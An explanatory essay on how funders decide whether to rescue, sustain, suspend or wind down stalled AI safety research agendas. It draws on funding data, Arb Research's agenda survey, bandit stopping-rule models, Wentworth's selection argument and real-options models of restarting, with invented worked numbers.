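# Rescuing or winding down AI safety research agendas that have stalled

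## The choice a funder faces when a research agenda stalls

AI safety research is technical work aimed at keeping current and future AI systems from causing large unintended harm. Researchers divide it into agendas, each a connected set of problems and methods that a group pursues because it expects them to help make AI safe. Interpretability researchers, for example, study the internals of trained models to work out what they compute. AI control researchers assume that a model may be trying to subvert its operators and look for ways to get useful work out of it anyway.

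A research agenda stalls when, for a sustained period, it produces fewer results, loses people or loses the confidence of its supporters. The funder can then rescue it with concentrated funding, keep it going with a small amount, suspend it so that someone can restart it later, or close it in an orderly way. The choice is difficult mainly because a stall can come from a wrong idea, a weak team or a shortage of money, and these look much the same from outside.

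### Who pays for the work

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which mainly gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient Giving's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking put its commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone.

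The other philanthropic sums are smaller. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek grants, lists $35 million in 89 grants for 2025 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, through which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn gives, and a planned $20–40 million for 2026. For 2026 it also lists about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Both figures are rough. The Longview figure is double the amount for the first half of the year, and the table counts some money twice because funders give through one another. Still, Coefficient accounts for a little over half of the bulletin's total for 2026, so for many groups its decision alone can settle whether an agenda continues.

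The British government funds AI safety research through two bodies. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which began in July 2025 with £15 million, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. UK AISI has since put the total at £27 million, including partners' contributions. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million.

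The AI laboratories mostly employ their own safety researchers. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), an annual survey by a research consultancy, estimated that safety teams made up under 5 per cent of staff at the highest of five large laboratories and under 1 per cent at the lowest. The laboratories give outsiders modest sums compared with philanthropists. The AI Safety Fund, which their industry body supports, gave one cohort of 11 grantees a little over $5 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. A laboratory can also end an agenda by reassigning its researchers, without refusing anyone a grant.

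Money on this scale is recent. In July 2023 *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now*, a forum post that passed on grantmakers' casual remarks, reported that funders, who used to run out of good projects first, were now running out of money first. One commenter traced the shortage to the collapse of the crypto exchange FTX, which had encouraged many new projects and left some promised grants unpaid. The biggest funders no longer have this problem. Several commenters also thought that Open Philanthropy had too few grantmakers to hand out its money, and Coefficient still names staff time as the main limit on doing more.

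In 2023, rescuing a struggling agenda used money that would otherwise have gone to another applicant, but in late 2026, at least at the largest funder, it mostly uses grantmakers' hours and researchers' years.

A large total does not mean that every agenda is well funded. Transformer counted only about $12 million of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants as technical alignment and oversight work, a small part of the $168 million that Coefficient reports for its wider category. A good share of the growth since then has gone to a few teams: $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment organisation under Geoffrey Irving; more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research; and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. Coefficient explains grants of this size by its high confidence in the teams, and a stalling agenda has trouble inspiring that confidence.

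### How a stall looks, and what may lie behind it

Four signs usually lead a funder to ask whether to rescue an agenda or wind it down. The group publishes less or publishes smaller results, people leave, the leaders stop expecting the work to succeed and sometimes write this publicly, or the method fails to beat a simple baseline, meaning the plainest technique that could do the same job. If a team spends three years on a tool for detecting deception inside a model, and a basic classifier trained in an afternoon detects it equally well, the tool has lost its main practical justification, even if it remains interesting science.

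Of these signs, losing to a baseline is the most informative because it bears on the idea itself, provided the team ran the comparison competently. The other three could have almost any cause.

If the idea is wrong, because its central assumption is false or the problem is too hard for anyone to solve at present, more money will fund more failed attempts. If the idea is sound but the team lacks a skill or its members have fallen out, the agenda needs different people. If the group has never had enough money, it may be below critical mass, the size a research group needs to produce much, however good its idea. Two researchers can hardly design experiments, maintain the code and train newcomers at once, and a project usually ends when one of them leaves.

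An underfunded group publishes little, loses its best people to steadier jobs and ends up with a discouraged leader, and so does a group with a wrong idea. The causes also reinforce one another. When a funder who doubts the idea trims the grant, the strongest researcher takes the cut as a sign to leave. The next reviewer then finds a weak team, which makes the original doubt look right whether or not it was.

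In some fields, results eventually correct a mistaken diagnosis. A commenter in the 2023 funding thread argued that clinical trials give cancer research a reliable signal of progress even when much of the work is poor, and that alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend) has no signal of that quality. A funder has to rely on circumstantial evidence, such as whether another group got further with the same idea or whether output per person held steady while the budget shrank. When only one group works on an agenda, the funder can't compare groups either.

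### The 2025 survey and its Graveyard

Arb Research's review is the closest thing the field has to a census. The 2025 edition, the third, sorts about 800 links into roughly 70 agendas, up from about 300 links in 2024 and 200 in 2023. Part of that rise reflects more thorough searching, and Arb estimates that the field itself is growing by around 20 per cent a year. It defines an agenda loosely, by "similar methods, similar aims, or something sociological about leaders and collaborators", and notes that one can range from a tightly organised programme to many people who do not think of themselves as a group.

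Research agendas vary widely in size. Arb Research estimates that 1 to 10 full-time people work on tests of whether models can hide messages in their own output, 10 to 20 on tests of whether they can copy themselves, and more than 100 on red-teaming, in which researchers attack current models to find faults. More than 500 work on the routine adjustment of model behaviour that most laboratories do. Critical mass is therefore a concern for only some agendas.

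The review ends with a short list, headed "Graveyard", to which its authors moved agendas they know to be inactive. According to the *Methodology* page, they put agendas without public output during the year in a separate list, and for most of them first asked the people involved whether they had missed anything. The Graveyard includes "half of FAIR", Meta's fundamental AI research laboratory, with its work on JEPA, a design for models that learn by predicting abstract representations of data. It also includes "Science of Evals", the effort to make the testing of AI models more scientific, which the authors qualify with the words "but see". The separate list names Conjecture's Cognitive Software agenda, Coordinal Research and Workshop Labs, all of them active as far as the authors know.

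A funder can learn little more from the Graveyard than that an agenda has gone quiet. It gives no causes, so an agenda whose idea was refuted is listed the same way as one whose team had no funding. It also gives no funding amounts. The *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had hoped to show funders what others had already funded, but conceded that this "proves to be hard", and the 2025 review does not collect funding figures.

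An agenda's name can also make it hard to tell whether the work has stopped. "Science of Evals" went into the Graveyard in the same year that evaluation work had grown so large that Arb Research gave it a top-level section. Researchers may have stopped using the label and kept doing some of the work. Work on agent foundations, the mathematical study of what an agent is, continued after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute closed the team that had made the agenda famous.

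The review also counts outputs, including papers that report a retreat from an agenda, so an agenda in steep decline can look busy. For example, the 2025 edition lists among Google DeepMind's papers of the year its report that it was giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a leading interpretability tool. The review's authors acknowledge that they spent about two hours on each entry, are not specialists in most of the subjects and used only public information. A reader from the company AE Studio found that the titles listed for the company's own agenda did not exist, although the links led to real work.

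The first edition, *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* (2023), criticized the field's lack of common knowledge of "what is abandoned and why". In the Effective Altruism Forum version, one author added that the live agendas "have changed completely" in his five years in the field. With that much turnover, many agendas have probably ended without anyone deciding to end them.

### The four choices

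A concentrated rescue is a large, time-limited grant meant to bring a stalling agenda up to the size at which it can work. The time limit matters as much as the size because it forces the funder to decide again when the grant ends. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) describes commitments from several funders that would take one safety nonprofit from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year. FAR.AI was already growing, so this was not a rescue, but a rescue would need to support a similar expansion at a group with a much less attractive record.

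Low-level continuation gives a team enough money to survive but too little to grow. Sometimes this is deliberate, as with a bridge grant, a small grant that keeps a team together until its other funders decide. A bridge grant has a natural end. Continuation without one tends to happen because nobody wants to refuse a renewal. It can also be the least informative option, because if the group is too small to be productive, another year of weak results won't help the funder work out the cause.

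Dormancy is a deliberate pause in active work on an agenda that someone could later restart. How easily they could do so depends on the restart cost, the money and time needed to make the agenda productive again. A funder can keep that cost down by paying for a warm core, which consists of a few people and maintained records. Records alone are rarely enough, because much of any research programme is tacit knowledge, the unwritten know-how that people hold and use in practice. A warm core gives the funder option value, the worth of being able to resume if circumstances change, for example if a new generation of models makes a once impossible experiment easy.

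An orderly wind-down is a planned end of funding, with notice, money for the transition, help for staff and a record of the work. It often includes an exit grant, a final grant that gives the recipient time to find other funders or to close. The funder ought to consider redeployment too, which means moving researchers to other work. Without an orderly wind-down, the funder may refuse a renewal only a few weeks before the salaries run out. A careful wind-down also leaves the agenda close to dormant, because restarting it mostly requires a good record and a few willing former members.

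Past spending should not decide whether a funder rescues a stalled agenda or winds it down. Money or effort that no present choice can recover is a sunk cost, and putting more into a failing agenda because of what has already gone into it is called escalation of commitment. Eight wasted years are not in themselves a reason to close an agenda either. Past years matter only as evidence about what the next year would bring.

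### The case for rescue and the case for closing

Those who favour rescue can argue that if an agenda has only ever had five people, a lack of results is weak evidence against the idea, because a group that small might have produced little even if the idea was good. A series of small grants can use up years without settling the matter. A large grant with an end date might settle it, because if a properly staffed team still gets nowhere, the funder has learned something it could not have learned from an underfunded one. Delay also makes rescue harder. Coefficient argues that organisations need calendar time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more than money in two years. A team that has scattered has to spend that time again and recover the knowledge its members took with them. And since money is not the main limit on the largest funder, lack of it seems a poor reason to lose an idea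 that nobody has properly tried.

The case for closing a stalled agenda rests mainly on the shortage of people. Coefficient writes that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, so a rescue keeps researchers from other promising work. Grantmakers' time is also scarce, and a rescue takes it up twice, first to design the grant and then to judge the results. A rescue is also a less reliable test of an agenda than it sounds. Without an agreed measure of progress, an enlarged team will nearly always have something to show at the end, and a funder who has just spent $20 million on it will want to see success. The commenter who drew the comparison with cancer expected a hypothetical $100 billion of government money to fill the field with useless projects that looked relevant, and a rescue carries a smaller version of that risk. Coefficient also thinks AI that transforms society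 may arrive within a few years, which would leave a programme that needs a decade less chance to be useful.

The choice depends a good deal on what the researchers would do next. An engineer from a closed interpretability project can probably join another safety team within a month or two, in which case closing the project frees them for better work. A mathematician who has spent ten years on the theory of agents may have no obvious place elsewhere in the field. If she leaves it, the funder saves a salary, which the largest funders can easily afford, but no other agenda gains a researcher.

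## Models of how long to fund an agenda that has produced no results

A year without results should lower a funder's confidence in an agenda, but how far depends on how soon a good agenda would have produced something. Economists study this question with bandit models, which are named after slot machines. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses players who each divide their effort between a safe machine with a known payoff and a risky machine that pays out at random moments if it is good and never if it is bad. For a research funder, the agenda is the risky machine and the best other use of the money is the safe one.

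### The stopping rule

The simplest model has four quantities. The funder estimates a probability p that the agenda is viable, meaning that it could ever produce a breakthrough. If it is viable, a breakthrough arrives at rate λ a year, so a λ of 0.2 means an average wait of five years. The breakthrough is worth V, and funding costs c a year.

Imagine 1,000 agendas, of which 300 are viable, with λ at 0.2. After five years about 190 of the viable ones have had their breakthrough and 110 have not. The 700 others are silent too. A funder who looks at one of the 810 silent agendas should therefore give it a chance of 110 in 810, or about 14 per cent, where it began at 30. In general, after t years of silence the estimate becomes

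p(t) = p·e^(−λt) / (p·e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

The numerator is the chance that the agenda is viable and has been unlucky so far. The denominator is that chance plus the chance that the agenda was never viable.

At the current p, funding costs c a year and produces a breakthrough worth V at an expected rate of pλ a year. The funder should therefore continue while pλV exceeds c and stop when p has fallen to c/(λV). Looking one step ahead is enough because p can only fall while there are no results, so if funding isn't worthwhile this month, it will be even less worthwhile next month. Bergemann and Hege (2001), in *The Financing of Innovation*, derive the same rule for a research project of uncertain merit, and in their version the interest rate does not affect the value of p at which funding should end. Past spending matters to the rule only because the years without results have lowered p.

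### A worked example

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose p is 0.3, λ is 0.2 and V is $100 million. A viable agenda then yields $20 million a year on average (λV) until its breakthrough.

At a cost of $2 million a year, the funder should stop when p, the chance that the agenda is viable, falls to 2/20, or 10 per cent. The stopping time is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance that the agenda is viable divided by the chance that it isn't. The odds start at 0.3/0.7, or 0.43, and must fall by a factor of 3.86 to reach 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. After t years without results, the odds have fallen by a factor of e^(λt), so with λ = 0.2, t is ln(3.86)/0.2, or about 6.75 years.

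Now suppose the agenda needs a concentrated rescue at $5 million a year to reach the same rate, perhaps because the work takes senior staff and a lot of computing. The funder should then stop when the probability falls to 5/20, or 25 per cent. The odds have to fall only from 0.43 to 0.33, which takes about 15 months.

The expected gain from this rescue is only about $0.6 million. The chance of a breakthrough within 15 months is 0.3 × (1 − 0.778), or 6.7 per cent, which is worth $6.67 million. A non-viable agenda uses the full 1.26 years of funding, and a viable one uses 1.11 years on average because a breakthrough sometimes ends the funding early. Weighted 70 to 30, the expected duration is 1.21 years, which costs $6.06 million.

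If the funder commits to three years and stops early only for a breakthrough, the chance of success rises to 13.5 per cent, which gives an expected value of $13.54 million. The expected duration also rises, to 2.78 years, and the expected cost to $13.88 million, so the longer rescue loses about $0.35 million on average. By the end of the third year, the chance that the agenda is viable is 19 per cent, and the funder is paying $5 million a year for an expected return of $3.8 million a year.

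Small changes in the inputs move the answer a long way:

| Yearly cost | Starting p | λ | V | Belief at which to stop | Silence the funder should accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2m | 0.3 | 0.2 | $100m | 10% | 6.75 years |
| $5m | 0.3 | 0.2 | $100m | 25% | 15 months |
| $5m | 0.4 | 0.2 | $100m | 25% | 3.5 years |
| $5m | 0.2 | 0.2 | $100m | 25% | none: do not start |
| $5m | 0.3 | 0.2 | $200m | 12.5% | 5.5 years |
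| $5m | 0.3 | 0.5 | $100m | 10% | 2.7 years |

Under the rule, a grantmaker would refuse to rescue an alignment agenda costing $5 million a year if it had a 20 per cent chance of being viable, but would fund it for three and a half years if the chance were 40 per cent. No grantmaker knows an agenda's chances that precisely, so the rule is more useful for showing which disagreement matters than for setting a date to stop funding.

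A funder following this rule will also close some viable agendas. At $5 million a year, it stops when the chance of viability falls to 25 per cent, so one in four of the agendas it closes would have worked. At $2 million a year it waits longer, but one in ten of the agendas it closes would still have worked. This is a reason to keep records of closed agendas and to ask whether someone could restart them cheaply.

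The least realistic assumption is that a breakthrough is as likely in the first month as in the fifth year. A team that must first build tools has almost no chance of a breakthrough early on and a better chance later, so a lack of early results should lower confidence by less than the formula implies. Slow hiring is also a risk, because if the rescued team spent its first six months hiring at the full funding rate, the delay would cost the funder $2.5 million, several times the expected gain.

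### When a first result opens further choices

In the models discussed so far, a breakthrough pays out only once. Keller and colleagues use a model in which a good machine keeps paying out after its first success, and that success proves that the machine is good. A first result in AI safety could work the same way. If a team showed that it could reliably read a model's plans from its internals, the result would be useful in itself, and funders would also know that more money for the same work was likely to produce further results.

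The same rule applies, but V must also include the value of the results that follow the first breakthrough. If the $5 million agenda, once proven, yields further results worth $100 million each at the same rate of 0.2 a year, it produces an average of $20 million a year at a cost of $5 million, for a net gain of $15 million a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, $15 million a year forever is worth $150 million today. Adding this to the $100 million value of the first breakthrough raises V to $250 million. The stopping belief then falls from 25 to 10 per cent, and the funder should continue for 6.75 years without results instead of 1.25.

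This is probably the best argument for patience with a young agenda, but it is weaker if transformative AI is near. Suppose AI changes so much in five years that the agenda's results are worthless afterwards. A breakthrough today would then bring $100 million plus five years of net gains at $15 million a year, and each year of waiting would reduce the total by $15 million. Ignoring interest, the funder should give up after about three years without results. Two people who agree on everything else about an agenda can therefore differ by nearly four years on when to close it if only one of them expects transformative AI by 2031.

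### What a rescue buys

A rescue usually aims to raise λ. If λ rises in proportion to the money, so that $5 million a year buys a λ of 0.5 where $2 million bought 0.2, the funder gives up at the same belief, 10 per cent, and after spending the same total, $13.5 million. The larger team reaches that point in 2.7 years and the smaller one in 6.75. Keller and colleagues prove more generally that, as long as nothing is found, the total effort before stopping depends only on the starting and stopping beliefs.

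Since an earlier breakthrough is worth more than a later one, the efficient policy in the model is to fund at full intensity until the belief reaches the cut-off and then stop entirely, with no period of reduced funding. This counts against the low-level funding that many stalled agendas receive, but the result assumes that returns are proportional to funding. If a fifth researcher adds less than the fourth, a funder may do better to support a small team for longer.

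For a team below critical mass, λ is close to zero even if the agenda is viable. If λ were zero, p(t) would stay at p forever, because a viable agenda would produce no results, just like a hopeless one.

If two researchers have published nothing of note in six years, a funder who assumes that they worked at a λ of 0.2 will lower the estimate from 30 to 11 per cent and refuse a $5 million rescue. If two people were too few to produce anything, the estimate should still be 30 per cent, and the rescue is worth trying for 15 months. A funder who thinks the two explanations equally likely arrives at 22 per cent, which is just too low to justify the rescue. Disagreements about whether to rescue a small team are therefore often about what two people could have achieved. A grantmaker can investigate this by finding out how many people it took to get results on similar problems elsewhere, or what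 share of the pair's week went on fundraising and maintenance.

Rescuing such a team also provides information, because a lack of results would for the first time be evidence against the agenda. The strength of that evidence again depends on λ. At 0.2, the estimate that the agenda is sound falls only from 30 to 25 per cent after 15 months without results, and to 19 per cent after three years. For an agenda that would produce a breakthrough every year if it were sound, the estimate would fall to about 2 per cent over the same three years. It is therefore reasonable to hope that a properly staffed attempt will settle the matter for agendas with fast experiments, such as tests of a detection tool on existing models, but much less so for a mathematical theory of agency.

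The central problem in the game that Keller and colleagues study is that every player sees every result, so each would like someone else to pay for the experiments. If the players choose separately, then in the simplest equilibria they all stop at the belief where a lone player would stop, regardless of their number. For the $5 million agenda that keeps paying, with interest at 10 per cent, that belief is 10 per cent, and the total effort is 6.75 funded years. Two funders acting together would continue down to about 6 per cent, for a total of roughly 9.3 funded years. Sharing the cost more evenly, or taking turns, speeds up the learning. Philanthropists who all want AI to be safe have less reason to free-ride than competing oil companies, though each may still prefer that another foundation pay for a doubtful project.

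### Staged money and late bad news

The stopping rule assumes that the funder knows what the team has tried. In practice the funder relies mostly on the team's reports, and the team's salaries depend on the next renewal. Bergemann and Hege model this conflict with venture capital and company research in mind, and say it also arises for governments, universities and research foundations. In their account, researchers may hold back bad news because they are overconfident or because they rationally want to prolong the search.

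In the model, an entrepreneur with a research idea asks an investor for money in each period and can either spend it on the project or divert it to private ends. Diverting the money reveals nothing about the idea, so the project looks as promising as before and the entrepreneur can ask for another round. Because success ends the funding, the entrepreneur's share of the prize must outweigh all the future money they would lose by succeeding early.

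Bergemann and Hege use the term relationship financing for cases where the investor can see how the money is spent but cannot enforce it by contract. As time passes without results, the chance of success falls, and the prize has less room to repay the investor and still motivate the entrepreneur. The investor can respond only by releasing money more slowly, so funding dwindles and then ends too early. It ends when the believed chance of success is still twice the efficient stopping point, because the project must cover both the investor's cost and what the entrepreneur could gain by diverting the money. In the example above, the $2 million agenda would close at 20 per cent instead of 10, a point that uninterrupted funding would reach in about 2.7 years. The $5 million rescue would need a starting belief above 50 per cent, so it would never begin.

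Under arm's-length financing, the investor cannot see how the money is spent, so the investor automatically lowers the estimate of the project's prospects after each period without results, whatever the entrepreneur says. This has the advantage that the entrepreneur cannot keep the estimate high by stalling, and both sides know that the money will run out on a finite schedule. Funding still ends too early, because the entrepreneur controls the information and has to be paid for that. The 2001 draft concluded that arm's-length contracts always give the project a higher value. The abstract of the 2005 journal version presents the choice as a trade-off, so this section does not rely on the stronger conclusion.

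Researchers at a safety nonprofit rarely pocket grant money, and a grantmaker takes no share of a prize, so the doubled threshold should not apply exactly. But a milder form of the incentive remains. Bergemann and Hege note that their model works equally well if the researcher saves effort instead of taking money. A team can also spend rescue funding on the parts of the problem it enjoys, or report every six months that the decisive experiment is nearly ready.

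It is harder to decide when to stop funding an agenda if the team says it never had enough people to test the idea properly. An underfunded team with a good idea would say this, but it is also the most useful claim a team with a failed idea can make, because it gives the funder a reason to disregard the years without results. The funder can check part of the claim by asking for a list of the experiments the team attempted and abandoned. If the list contains many competent failures, the team was big enough to learn something.

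Venture capitalists handle the conflict with staged financing, according to the research that Bergemann and Hege cite. They pay in instalments tied to explicit benchmarks and keep the right to replace the founders. For the invented rescue, a first stage of 15 months with a real decision about whether to continue is worth about $0.95 million more than a promise of three years. That figure leaves out the difficulty of hiring, since good researchers are reluctant to leave steady jobs for a 15-month contract. A funder can reduce this problem by guaranteeing salaries for a few months after a negative decision, which also makes it easier for the team to admit that the idea has failed.

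### Wentworth's selection argument

All of these models assume that results are a sign of viability. In *The Field of AI Alignment*, John Wentworth (2024) argued that in alignment research they mostly are not. He compared alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his view, most of them work on problems that are easy to make progress on, whether or not humanity's survival depends on solving them.

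His main explanation is selection, which he illustrates with two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a short grant. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot check the answer. After a few months she understands why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves to another field. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. He soon has some toy results, so he carries on. Funders keep paying him because they can see his results, even though they cannot easily measure whether his work helps humanity survive. When this happens across a whole field, most people end up working on the easy problems.

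Wentworth added a second mechanism, in which researchers glimpse the hard part of a problem, see no way to make progress on it and switch to something easier. He also suggested that AI companies adopt whichever theory of safety lets them keep racing. He offered no data for these claims. He assumed that most of the field works on the wrong problems, linking to other posts for the argument, and admitted he was speculating about researchers' thinking.

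The argument exposes a weakness in the bandit model, which assumes that a bad agenda never succeeds and that a single success therefore proves an agenda viable. Bob would have gotten his toy results whether or not debate could ever keep a very capable system honest. Such results should raise a funder's estimate of an agenda only to the extent that viable agendas produce them more often than hopeless ones do. One result doubles the odds that the agenda is viable if viable agendas produce such results twice as often, and it should not change the odds if both kinds produce them equally often.

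In an invented example, Alice's and Bob's agendas each cost $1 million a year. Alice's has a 10 per cent chance of being viable, a λ of 0.02 and a V of $2 billion, so a year of it is worth $4 million in expectation. Bob's has a 90 per cent chance of being viable, a λ of 1 and a V of $1 million, so a year of it is worth $0.9 million, less than it costs. After three years, Bob has an 86 per cent chance of having a result to show, and Alice has a less than 1 per cent chance. A funder who renews grants based on visible results will probably keep Bob and drop Alice, although on these numbers it should do the reverse.

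But if the value of Bob's result rises to $10 million, a year of his work is worth $9 million, more than twice as much as hers. Wentworth conceded that the easy problems might turn out to be the right ones. Several commenters agreed that much current work goes to the easy problems for poor reasons. Others defended that work, which in the model means claiming a higher V for Bob's work.

One commenter drew an analogy with the history of AI. For years, some language researchers dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matching that ignored the real problem of meaning, but those methods kept improving until few could deny that they were progress. Progress on a hard problem often doesn't look like work on that problem. Others thought that the next generations of AI systems would do much of the remaining alignment research, so human researchers mainly need to make those systems trustworthy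 enough to help. If that is right, modest results on today's models are very valuable. Wentworth responded by asking whether a piece of work would still matter once someone had solved the rest of the problem, and he thought that most current work would not. He made a partial exception for interpretability, which he thought was plausibly on track if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have. His objection to interpretability is about λ, since he accepted that the results would be valuable and doubted only that they would come in time.

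In a different reply, about Alice, one researcher argued that the theoretical objections to eliciting latent knowledge and to debate were far from proofs of impossibility, and that people often abandon a line of work at the first apparent obstacle. The bandit model supports this when the only evidence is a lack of results. At a λ of 0.2, three months without a result should lower an estimate of 30 per cent only to 29. If Alice is right to quit after a few months, it must be because she has found an argument for quitting, and a funder should ask to read it before treating her departure as evidence about the agenda.

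The hardest objection for a funder sympathetic to Alice is that there is no practical point at which to stop. At $1 million a year, her agenda stays above the stopping belief for more than 70 years without results. Anyone can defend an agenda by claiming a small λ and an enormous V, and a funder won't live long enough to see a lack of results refute the claim. One commenter, who thought that good work might stay illegible for years, as Einstein's did, said that this makes it hard to decide whom to fund and offered no solution. The funder needs some other sign of progress, such as a proof that rules out a tempting approach or a definition that other researchers adopt, though even these are easier to judge in retrospect.

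Wentworth's own remedy was to recruit different researchers. He thought that people with roughly the technical breadth of a physics postdoc can see ways into the hard problems that typical recruits can't, and he cited the theorists at the ILIAD conference, many of whom he believed were making progress. If he is right, such researchers would raise λ on the hard agendas, though at least one commenter doubted that physicists would be so productive. A funder could test the claim with a few two-year fellowships, provided it agreed with the fellows beforehand on what would count as a way into a problem.

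## Models of suspending an agenda so that it can be restarted

A funder who follows the stopping rule will close some agendas that would have worked, but the loss is smaller if someone can reopen them later. Economists analyse choices like this as real options. A financial call option gives its holder the right, but not the duty, to buy a share later at a fixed price. A real option is a similar right over a project, such as the right to open a mine next year or reopen a laboratory. *Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) sets out a general theory of investment based on this analogy.

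### Why the threshold for starting is higher than the threshold for stopping

Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, analysed a firm that sells at a randomly changing price and pays a lump sum to enter its market and another to leave. He treated the idle firm and the active firm as call options on each other, since each can pay to become the other. The firm should enter when the price rises to a trigger above its running cost plus the interest on the entry cost, and leave when the price falls to a trigger below its running cost minus the interest on the exit cost. Between the two triggers, an idle firm should stay idle and an active firm should stay active. Economists call this hysteresis, and Dixit found it significant even when the lump sums were small.

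An invented example shows where the gap comes from. Suppose it costs $8 million to assemble a team for an agenda, and in a year the funder will learn whether the agenda is worth $16 million or $4 million, with equal probability. Running the team for that year would cost $1 million more than its results are worth. A funder with no team expects to gain $1 million by starting now, which is the average worth of $10 million minus the $8 million and the $1 million. If it waits, it pays the $8 million only in the good case and gains $8 million half the time, or $4 million on average, so it should wait. A funder that already has the team expects $9 million from keeping it and only $4 million from disbanding it and reassembling it in the good case, so it should continue the same agenda despite the year's loss.

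The second funder's decision depends on the $8 million it would have to spend again, not the $8 million it has already spent, so it is not committing the sunk cost fallacy. *Investment and Hysteresis* (Dixit, 1992) used the theory to explain why firms wait until prices are well above their costs before investing and then absorb losses for long periods before leaving. Likewise, a research funder can continue one agenda and refuse to restart an equally promising one without being inconsistent.

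### When suspension beats both

Dixit and Pindyck's theory also covers a firm that can suspend its operations, pay a small upkeep cost and start again later. Martin and Brandão, in *Oversupply of Offshore Drilling Rigs and Optimal Strategy*, applied this model to deepwater oil drillships after the oil price crash of 2014 had left almost half of them idle. They put the cost of running a ship at $125,000 a day, upkeep during suspension at $15,000 a day, reactivation at $60 million and scrap value at about $29 million.

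An owner who expected the daily rate for hiring a ship to stay the same forever would suspend the ship if the rate were below about $110,000 and reactivate it if the rate were above about $118,000. With rates as volatile as they had been, the model's thresholds are about $69,000 and $203,000, and the owner should scrap a suspended ship only if the rate falls to about $61,000. At the market rate of the time, about $114,000, a working ship should on these figures have kept working, although it was losing $11,000 a day, and a suspended one should have stayed suspended.

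Suspending the ship was the best choice only if volatility was above roughly 30 per cent a year, upkeep cost less than about $7 million a year, reactivation cost less than about $85 million and scrapping brought in less than about $55 million. Otherwise the owner did better to scrap it.

For a research agenda, volatility corresponds to a real prospect that something will change the agenda's value. If nothing foreseeable could change it, the funder should close the agenda. Scrap value corresponds to what the researchers would achieve in other work. Since good people are scarcer than money in AI safety, the upkeep of a warm core should include the value of the work its members would otherwise do. If three researchers are paid $1 million a year in total but would produce $3 million worth of results a year on another team, keeping them waiting costs $3 million a year.

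Research also differs from drilling in a way that can favour suspending early. Weeds's *'Reverse Hysteresis'* (1999) models a firm searching for an invention that it will sell as soon as it is made, at a price that moves at random. If the discovery comes at a bad time, the firm takes the low price and loses its chance of a better one. When set-up costs are small and discovery is likely to be quick, the firm should therefore stop research while it still expects a profit, and resume when the price recovers. In the paper's numerical example, research breaks even when the invention is worth 1. The firm should start when the value rises to 2.36 and stop when it falls to 1.06, whereas in an equivalent model like Dixit's it would start at 1.31 and stop at 0.80.

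Alignment researchers can publish a proof now and use it ten years later, so the timing of the research matters mainly for results that go stale, such as a detailed map of the internals of a model that its developer will soon replace. A funder might reasonably suspend that kind of work and return to it when models look more like the dangerous ones.

### A rule for upkeep

Suppose an event that would make a dormant agenda valuable occurs at a rate of q per year. The revived agenda is then worth W before subtracting the cost of restarting it, which is K from a warm core and K′ from nothing. Maintaining the warm core costs m per year.

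When the event arrives, a funder with a warm core gains W − K. A funder without one gains W − K′ if W is larger than K′, and otherwise leaves the agenda closed and gains nothing. Having the warm core is therefore worth K′ − K in the first case and W − K in the second, which is the smaller of K′ and W, minus K. Multiplying this by the yearly rate gives the most that a funder should pay for upkeep:

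m < q × (min(K′, W) − K)

In an invented example, q is 0.1, K is $2 million and K′ is $12 million. If the revived agenda's value, W, is at least $12 million, upkeep is worth up to $1 million a year. At that limit, the funder would on average wait ten years and spend $10 million on upkeep to save $10 million on the restart. If W is $8 million, a cold restart would never be worthwhile, so the warm core preserves a gain of $6 million and the limit is $0.6 million a year. The interest rate does not change either limit, because it reduces the value of future upkeep and future savings in the same proportion.

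Without a deadline, claims about how important the agenda could be have little effect on the limit. It stays at $1 million for any W above $12 million, because a funder who badly wants the agenda back can always pay for a cold restart.

K′ should be the cost of restarting from the next cheapest form of preservation. If good records alone would reduce that cost from $12 million to $8 million, a warm core is worth at most $0.6 million a year more than the records. A later section takes up the historical question of how much records and people reduce the cost of a restart.

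Being able to suspend an agenda also changes the stopping rule. In the earlier example, the funder closed an agenda costing $5 million a year when the chance that it was viable fell to 25 per cent. If the alternative is to keep a warm core at $1 million a year, ending the full programme saves only $4 million a year, and the stopping point falls to 20 per cent. The funder would then wait about 32 months without results instead of 15, assuming that the full team would be at least as ready for the event as the warm core. W must also reflect what the funder has learned in that time, because an agenda that is 20 per cent likely to be viable is worth less on revival than one at 30 per cent, unless the event itself resolves the doubts.

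### What a deadline changes

For many funders the cost of a cold restart matters less than the time it takes. Suppose that time runs out at a rate d of 20 per cent a year, perhaps because AI companies build the systems that the agenda was meant to make safe. If a cold restart takes T = 3 years and a warm one is immediate, the chance that the cold restart finishes in time is e^(−0.2 × 3), or about 55 per cent. The rule becomes

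m < q × [(W − K) − max(W × e^(−dT) − K′, 0)]

With W at $20 million, a cold restart is worth about $11 million and costs $12 million, so the funder should not attempt it. The warm core now preserves the whole gain of $18 million, and the limit on upkeep rises from $1 million to $1.8 million a year. If the warm core needs six months to restart work, the limit is about $1.6 million a year.

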